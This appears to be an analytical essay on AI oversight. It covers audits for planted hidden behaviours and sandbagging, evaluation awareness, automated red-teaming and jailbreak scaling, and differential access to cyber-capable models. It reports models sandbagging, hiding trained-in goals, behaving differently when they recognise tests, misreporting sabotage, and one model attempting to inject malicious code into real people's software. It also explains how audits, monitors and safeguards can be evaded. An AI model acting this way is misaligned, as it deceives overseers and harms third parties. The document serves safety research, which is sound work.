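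The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two actual sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would average 2.5. The contest was between two evenly matched groups of people, so it tested the auditors' methods and not the effect of more capable AI.

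In AuditBench, an AI audits other models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Examples include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They varied the training to produce 56 models and trained each one not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was newer and more capable than Llama. It investigated each target at length, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

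When Anthropic audits its own new models, the auditor is no more capable than the model it audits. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the investigator used to be a less restricted version of the previous frontier model, so that no model graded itself. For Mythos Preview, the company used both the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. Scores followed the same trends with either investigator, so the company found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. This is some evidence that the auditor is loyal, but two models from one developer could share a bias or a blind spot.

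| Test | Investigator | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron explanations, 2023 | GPT-4 | GPT-2 |
| MAIA, 2024 | GPT-4V | Vision networks |
| Sandbagging game, 2025 | Three or four people | Llama 3.3 70B, trained by three or four other people |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview |

The last row is closest to the situation developers face. It is also the only row that cannot have a success rate, because Mythos Preview had no planted secret, so nobody knows what the investigators missed.

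### When looking inside beats asking

AuditBench gives the fullest comparison of white-box and black-box tools, and the black-box tools produced the best results. One of these, text completion, gives the target raw text to continue outside the usual chat format. Another makes the target write the user's next message, and a third, prefilling, supplies the first words of the target's reply. These tools helped only when a second model generated varied prompts for them.

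| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three, with the auditor writing its own prompts | about 35% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |

In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the targets that were easiest to audit. The tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often name, and activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's internal activity in words. They also included steering, which adds a pattern to the activity to push the model towards a trait such as honesty.

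One of those easier targets was sceptical about AI regulation but showed it only when specific laws came up. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone. Tools for examining the target's internals helped. The auditor succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed components related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it did just as well without looking inside the target, succeeding in 15 runs when it used text completion with prompts from a second model.

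On targets whose training had explicitly penalised confessions, white-box tools made the auditor slightly worse, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. These tools read a model's internals, and they lost their value even though the training had only taught the models what not to say. Steering the targets towards honesty consistently hurt the auditor's performance and cut overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

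The auditor was responsible for some of these failures. It never used the plain text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the target was cheating on coding tests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and did not find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think agents may get better at using the evidence their tools provide as they become more capable. That is a reasonable version of the conversion assumption, but AuditBench's main results do not test it because they come from one auditor and one base model.

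White-box tools did better in the sandbagging game. The auditors used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern such as deception in a model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues found these much more effective than black-box methods, which failed when a sandbagger had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers. The results probably differ from AuditBench's because the behaviours there show up in conversation once the auditor finds the right prompt, whereas a good imitation of a weaker model leaves little evidence in the text. The opposing team had also trained harmless quirks into the models, such as an overuse of double negatives, and these set off false alarms in the probes.

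The most effective method in that game required access to the model but no understanding of it. The auditors trained each model on a single correct answer from the test it might be failing on purpose, and every sandbagger returned to full performance. Some honest models also improved, so the training removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now, but warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. The trusted side also relied on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, to write the correct answers, and nobody could supply such answers for a task that only the audited model can do.

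### How long the advantage could last

Overseers can still read the parameters of a more capable model, but they may not be able to understand them, and the model may have better ways to pass an audit.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. To pass, a misaligned model would have to hide its intentions from every method, including tests in which overseers "can manipulate its inputs and internal states in arbitrary ways". The essay argues that no model at about the level of a human expert is likely to manage this. It expects the argument to start failing for systems that reason much better than people do, because they may evade the audits in ways no human tester could have anticipated.

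Part of the argument is that a model cannot plan much in its internal activity alone, so its planning will leave traces in its written reasoning. That limit has since loosened. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier solved only problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

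Models' accounts of their own work are also becoming less reliable. UK AISI placed models partway through a task that they had apparently begun to sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its account of the work disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why. The discrepancy strengthens the case for white-box tools, because an auditor who relied on the model's own account would often be misled.

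Each time developers retrain a model because it failed an audit, they also make it a little more likely that the model that finally passes is a misaligned one the audit cannot catch. The risk depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose that aligned models always pass and that the audit misses 1 misaligned model in 100. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only 1 attempt in 100 does, the figure is about 50%.

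### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, mostly helps the audited side, since a model that can tell a test from real use can behave well in the test and differently afterwards. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test. Better general reasoning makes such clues easier to spot.

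UK AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Mythos Preview had privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts in Anthropic's own testing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure an increase.

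Anthropic has a stricter measure that does allow comparisons between models. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model's internal activity links its awareness of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without this information, readers cannot tell how much to discount the audit's results.

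A simple calculation shows how large the discount could be. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it takes a situation to be real, and r the share of tests that it recognises. In the worst case it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so that

$$\text{observed rate of misbehaviour} = (1 - r)\,m$$

The Mythos Preview audit consisted of 2,300 sessions, according to *Section 4a* of the summary of Anthropic's assessment. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in 1 of every 1,000 situations that it takes to be real. If it never recognised a test, 2,300 independent sessions would have about a 90% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognised 96% of the tests, the chance would fall to about 9%, and auditors would need 25 times as many sessions to restore the original chance by testing alone. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that considers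 whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or change its behaviour.

During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Believing that nothing is real can therefore make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

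XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. Their training may have improved, or they may have been more aware of being evaluated. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, but good behaviour in tests is consistent with both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

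Evaluation awareness would do no harm in a model that behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, but an audit would still have to establish whether a model is consistent in this way. Overseers could also use their access to the model's internals to find the activity that represents awareness of a test, suppress it, and run the test again. They would have to show that the edit changed only the model's belief about its situation, and the false confessions in AuditBench are a reason not to assume that it did.

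### Turning internal activity into text

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for doing this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

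Neel Nanda's team made a similar change, which he described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the cases that influenced him. His team now looks for tasks on today's models where an experiment can show whether an interpretability method helps.

Using an AI to translate a model's internal activity is a sensible goal, but a more modest one than a full account of the model's mechanisms, which would have let people check for a hidden aim themselves. People who rely on a translator depend on another AI system's report, so they must again assume that system is loyal. AI-written explanations can also mislead overseers, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found fault with even the most confident of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2. Overseers can test a translation by editing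 the activity it describes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation implies. As models grow, the value of white-box access will depend heavily on whether such checks keep working when the translator is no more capable than the model it translates.

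## Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model misbehave, whatever its aims, while an audit is a search for aims hidden inside the model. In automated red-teaming, an AI model does the search. The tester, human or AI, poses as an attacker and tries to get past the model's safeguards, which include its training to refuse harmful requests and separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests of a given kind. AI agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

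The developer's tester and the outside attacker do the same task, so a model that gets better at it helps whoever runs it. The proposal therefore relies on developers having better models than attackers (access) and finding and repairing flaws first (timing), more than on a conversion assumption. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) states the timing assumption in describing how the company uses automated red-teaming on its browser agent to find and patch exploits "before they're weaponized in the wild". Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If so, the company would have to keep its lead indefinitely.

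### What searching first is worth

Suppose a model has 100 flaws. The developer's tester finds a share p of them, and the developer repairs those. Attackers then search with their own tools and find a share q of whatever is left. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

$$100\,(1-p)\,q$$

| Developer's tester finds | Attackers' tools find | Flaws attackers can use |
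|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 50% | 5 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 |

In the first three rows both sides improve equally, but the gains do not cancel out. The outcome gets worse when both go from 10% to 50%, because attackers become good enough to find many of the flaws that the tester still misses, and improves when both go from 50% to 90%, because the tester misses so few. The number of missed flaws that attackers find falls to 5 if the developer has the better tools, and rises to 45 if attackers get a better model after the developer has finished testing.

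In practice, the tester's and attacker's searches for flaws are unlikely to be independent. An attacker whose model resembles the tester's will tend to find the same flaws, which the developer has already fixed. Shared blind spots make AI critics less useful, but here they help the developer, at least until an attacker uses a different kind of tool.

The calculation also depends on repairs working. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), automated methods usually record that an attack succeeded but not which condition made it possible, so developers rely on general screening instead. Developers also cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

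### More than 600 pairs of attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how an attack's success depends on the abilities of both the attacker and the target. The study tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 open-weight attacker models and 29 target models, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker applied four published methods that imitate human testers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A separate model judged the replies, and each pair's score came from its most successful method.

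Models with safety training usually refuse to take part in red-teaming, so the researchers first retrained the attacker models to remove the refusals, which changed their general ability very little. Developers who want a model to test for them face the same problem. This is an unusual failure of the loyalty assumption, because the tester's safety training is what keeps it from helping its own side. A tester that held back on purpose would do the same damage and be harder to notice.

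Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. As targets' scores rose, their vulnerability fell slowly at first, then sharply once they outscored the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%.

Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, and less strongly with scores in science and mathematics. The difference is only suggestive, because capable models do well in nearly every subject. But if attacking well depends partly on persuasion, developers who test a new model mainly for dangerous scientific knowledge could underestimate how well it can attack.

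For each target, the researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to the capability gap. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, the gap and the predicted success rate are

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta+b)}}$$

This has the same shape as the Elo formula. With the median values across targets, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests against a target with the same score.

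To forecast how human testers will do, Panfilov and colleagues treated a person as an attacker who scores 89.8%. With their median values, the formula gives these results:

| Target's score | Human tester succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | under 1% |

The direction of this forecast is more believable than its numbers. On the formula's scale, a rise in test score from 95% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84%, so predictions about very capable targets depend on just a few multiple-choice questions. Human testers also learn as they go, reusing a trick that worked on one request for the next, and the four methods do not fully capture this. In the study, better methods kept attacks workable across a wider capability gap.

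Each curve holds one target fixed and varies the attacker, so its slope shows how much a more capable attacker gains. A further weakness of the forecast is that it applies the same slope to more capable targets, which assumes that a gain in the target's ability protects it as much as an equal gain helps the attacker. The main evidence for this assumption is that a curve fitted to one family of open-weight models, Qwen2.5, came close to the results for closed frontier models that were not part of the fit.

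### What a failed attack means

If the forecast is roughly right, a more capable target will better resist weak attackers, but weak testers will also miss more of its failures. When last year's tester finds fewer jailbreaks in this year's model, the model may have fewer flaws, or the tester may no longer be able to find them. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, warns that a fixed attacker may find a shrinking share of a stronger model's failures, which would make safety seem to improve faster with model size than it does.

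Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. In more than 3,700 hours of red-teaming, people found only one fully successful attack on them. UK AISI then built an automated method that beat the filters, so the human results alone had made them look much stronger than they were.

Test results also go out of date. Suppose a company deploys a model that scores 80% when the best downloadable attacker scores 62%. On the median curve, that attacker succeeds 9% of the time. Once someone releases an open-weight model that scores 80%, the success rate rises to 31%, and with one that scores 88% it reaches 56%, although the company has changed nothing. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out. How soon such models come out also matters for software security.

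Some attackers do better than a general score would suggest. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that off-the-shelf reasoning models could jailbreak models from the previous generation and sometimes from their own. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes specially trained attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework may miss such cases, but note that attackers trained against one target often do badly against newer ones.

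### General ability as a stand-in for safeguards

The study uses MMLU-Pro to measure both attacking skill and defence. It is a reasonable measure of attacking skill, because each curve compares many attackers against the same target. It is a much weaker measure of defence, because a multiple-choice test does not directly measure how much work a company has put into safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred a measure such as the computation used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose it.

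Four early Llama models, Llama 2 in three sizes and the smaller Llama 3, resisted attacks far better than their general ability scores predicted. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the smaller Llama 3 seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models were closer to the general pattern. The study left the four early models out of both the fitted relation between a target's score and its vulnerability and the human forecast. This is understandable, but it removes the cases in which safety work mattered most, so general ability looks like a better guide to vulnerability than it is.

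The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks in a public competition targeting AI agents. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defences. It adds that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its filters have not kept up with it.

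The two results partly conflict, possibly because Panfilov and colleagues compared models across a very wide range, from about a billion parameters to the frontier, where differences in ability are large enough to be visible in the results. Among leading models, safeguards vary much more than ability does. In an index by the security company F5 Labs (2026), the latest flagship models had average capability scores between about 38% and 53%, while security scores ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. This is a vendor's own index, but it fits the institute's explanation better than the idea that greater intelligence makes models secure.

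### How attack and defence scale

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines how much attackers and defenders each gain from more effort. The experiments mainly used simple tasks such as recognising spam, where it is obvious whether an attack has worked, and models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The defence was adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking the model and training it on the attacked examples with the right answers.

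Model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On the spam task, one model was more than 50 times larger than another and still easier to attack. Adversarial training helped at every size, but when a defender doubled the computation used for training, an attacker could restore the old success rate by using less than twice as much computation as before. For instance, if the computation an attacker needs rises with the square root of the defender's, a defender who uses four times as much only forces the attacker to use twice as much.

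This gap narrowed as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Canale reanalysed their data to see how much defence a larger model needs. To bring the success rate of a fixed attack down to 10%, the computation required grew as

$$\text{defence computation} \propto N^{0.60}$$

where N is the number of parameters. The computation used to train these models in the first place grew in proportion to N. Between the smallest and largest models, which differ in size by a factor of about 340, defence fell from roughly 0.3% of that training computation to 0.03%.

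That is encouraging for developers, with some reservations. The smaller models went through a different version of the training, which may exaggerate the benefit of size, and the attack stayed the same throughout. The result also depended on how good the tester was. No model trained against a weaker attack, whatever its size, reached the 10% target against the stronger one. A developer whose tester is weaker than the real attackers could spend a great deal on training and still miss the target.

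Two other studies suggest that the benefits of more computation are uneven. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attack takes and found that larger models strongly deter attacks that need a lot of it but give minimal protection against those that need little. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that letting a model compute longer before answering protects it more if the developer has already trained it to resist attacks.

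*Claudini* (2026) shows what happens when AI improves the attack methods themselves, which none of the work above does. AI agents received a library of more than 30 published methods and a fixed computation budget, and had to devise better methods. Their best one succeeded in 100% of attempts against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. One of the two best agents was Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, so outsiders can run this kind of search too.

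Developers keep one advantage because the methods need access to the target's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. The agents did much worse without the library, and most of their progress came from recombining and tuning existing ideas. The paper proposes that developers treat such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. This seems right, since attackers can download comparable agents.

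### Who is gaining

The clearest sign of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts timed how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They found one for a leading system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The UK government described this as an improvement between model generations, but the comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas.

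The institute has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its report. Protection also varies by type of request within a single model. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A 40-fold gain in one category is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain in others.

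Later results are similar. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. CybersecAsia reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that the model was unavailable for a time after the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic says its new filter blocks that exploit in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's own testing had missed the flaw, so the timing assumption failed, though the people who found the flaw were not criminals.

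The fullest comparison of safeguards is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, the team tested four flagship models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They built a toolkit that combines known types of jailbreak, then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in one area.

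| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. The expert didn't tailor them to any one model, and they mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. Human testers working alone may be becoming less competitive, but a person who knows what tends to work can still make an automated search far more productive.

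Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that the expert's choices had exposed in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more jailbreaks in every other area. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest models' results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and say that other developers could close the gap using methods already public.

A score of zero is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The toolkit used the same prepared attacks on every model and by design excluded methods that adapt to a target's responses, which are among the most powerful. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, though the UK institute had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI had changed those safeguards since then, so the two teams may have tested different defences. The costs also apply only to an attacker who already has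 FAR.AI's toolkit.

Successful attacks may be becoming rarer on the best-defended models, but that doesn't guarantee a lower risk, because each success now gives the attacker a more capable model. Jailbreaks used to make a model noticeably less capable, which limited what an attacker could do with it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions, and found that this loss shrank as models became more capable. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost almost nothing under nearly all the attacks.

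*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model within reach. A developer's testing protects only its own systems. The UK institute expects safeguards on the most capable models mainly to delay misuse. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. If a rival model has the same ability and costs $58 to jailbreak, there may be hardly any delay.

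## Giving defenders the strongest cyber models first

Most of the software that banks, hospitals and power grids run on contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker steal data, take control of a system or shut it down. A model that is good at finding these flaws helps both defenders, who can repair them, and attackers, who can exploit them. One proposal is to let defenders use the strongest model for a while before anyone else can. Its supporters openly state their assumptions about access and timing, so others can check how long the head start lasted and what defenders did with it.

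### From a principle to an access policy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general idea, called differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but possible to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be in place before many independent powers had such weapons.

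Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, where "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". He wants faster progress on technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, such as more secure software and cleaner indoor air to protect against pandemics.

A model that finds vulnerabilities is only defensive if the right people have it, so proposals for such models concern access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) for "differential access", under which developers would give defenders earlier or fuller access to cyber capabilities than others. In 2026 Anthropic applied the idea on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes as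 a differential access programme.

### Why equal effort can help attackers first

If defenders and attackers end up with the same tools, it isn't obvious that it matters who gets them first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. One of their cases is the search for zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's developers and users don't know about.

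Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

$$E[S] = \min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw. If there are ten flaws and each side finds x of them, the attacker can expect x(10 − x)/10 usable flaws. That number rises from 1.6 when each side finds 2 flaws to 2.5 when each finds 5, then falls to 1.6 when each finds 8 and to zero when each finds all ten. The red-teaming example with 100 flaws followed the same pattern.

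Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker new openings. As effort grows, the defender starts to run out of flaws to find. The pattern occurs only if the defence works wherever it is applied and the defender can eventually apply it everywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, then on average 2 missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 20 get through in an attack of 100. Equal growth in missiles and interceptors therefore helps the attacker at every level.

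The model also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. In practice, somebody has to write a patch, and users have to install it. In an extended version of the model where the defender repairs only a share r of the flaws it finds, the attacker can expect x(N − rx)/N usable flaws when each side finds x.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Defender repairs all it finds | Defender repairs half | Defender repairs one in eight |
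|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

The attacker's total peaks when x = N/(2r). If the defender repairs half or less of the flaws it finds (r ≤ 1/2), that peak lies at or beyond the last flaw, so better search tools shared by both sides never start to favour the defender.

Suppose an attacker and a defender can each find 2 flaws, and then the defender gets a head start with a model that finds 8. If the defender repairs all 8, the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect to find drops from 1.6 to 0.4. It returns to 1.6 when the attacker gets the model too, so the attacker is no better off than before the model existed. But if the defender has repaired only one of the 8 by then, the attacker can expect to find 7.2.

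Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automation might help defenders sooner if, as in red-teaming, both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows early signs of such overlap. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the security company that published Garrity's analysis, also reports that the start-up AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. However, overlap helps defenders only after a flaw is patched. Until then, it makes an attacker with a similar tool more likely to find the same flaw.

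### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's models were finding serious flaws before the restricted model appeared. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access would instead go to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating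 system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

The announcement states its timing assumption explicitly, warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It presents the project as an urgent attempt to use them for defence first. The project is also meant to give defenders "a durable advantage", but a temporary head start can do that only through repairs that outlast it.

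The assumption that only trusted users would have access failed almost immediately. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group had used the model since the day it was announced. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but still had access two weeks later. Anthropic was investigating and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

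David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have the model, but the incident doesn't establish that. It does show that each organisation added to such a programme increases both the amount of defensive work done and the number of ways the model could leak.

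Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. According to the update, no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of strong cyber models.

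Eighteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first model of its class open to everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that safeguards pass cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Selected defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. By then, Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

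From that point, attackers and defenders could use the same model, and the filters had to keep attackers from using its cyber capability. Amazon researchers got past the filters shortly after the launch. In October, Anthropic replaced its single partner list with three access levels that security professionals can apply for.

### How large the jump was

A head start helps defenders little if the restricted model is no better than those on sale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after the June release, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack).

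To compare models on exploit development, the research group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. This suggests Anthropic led its nearest rival by a few months, though the margin of error is wide.

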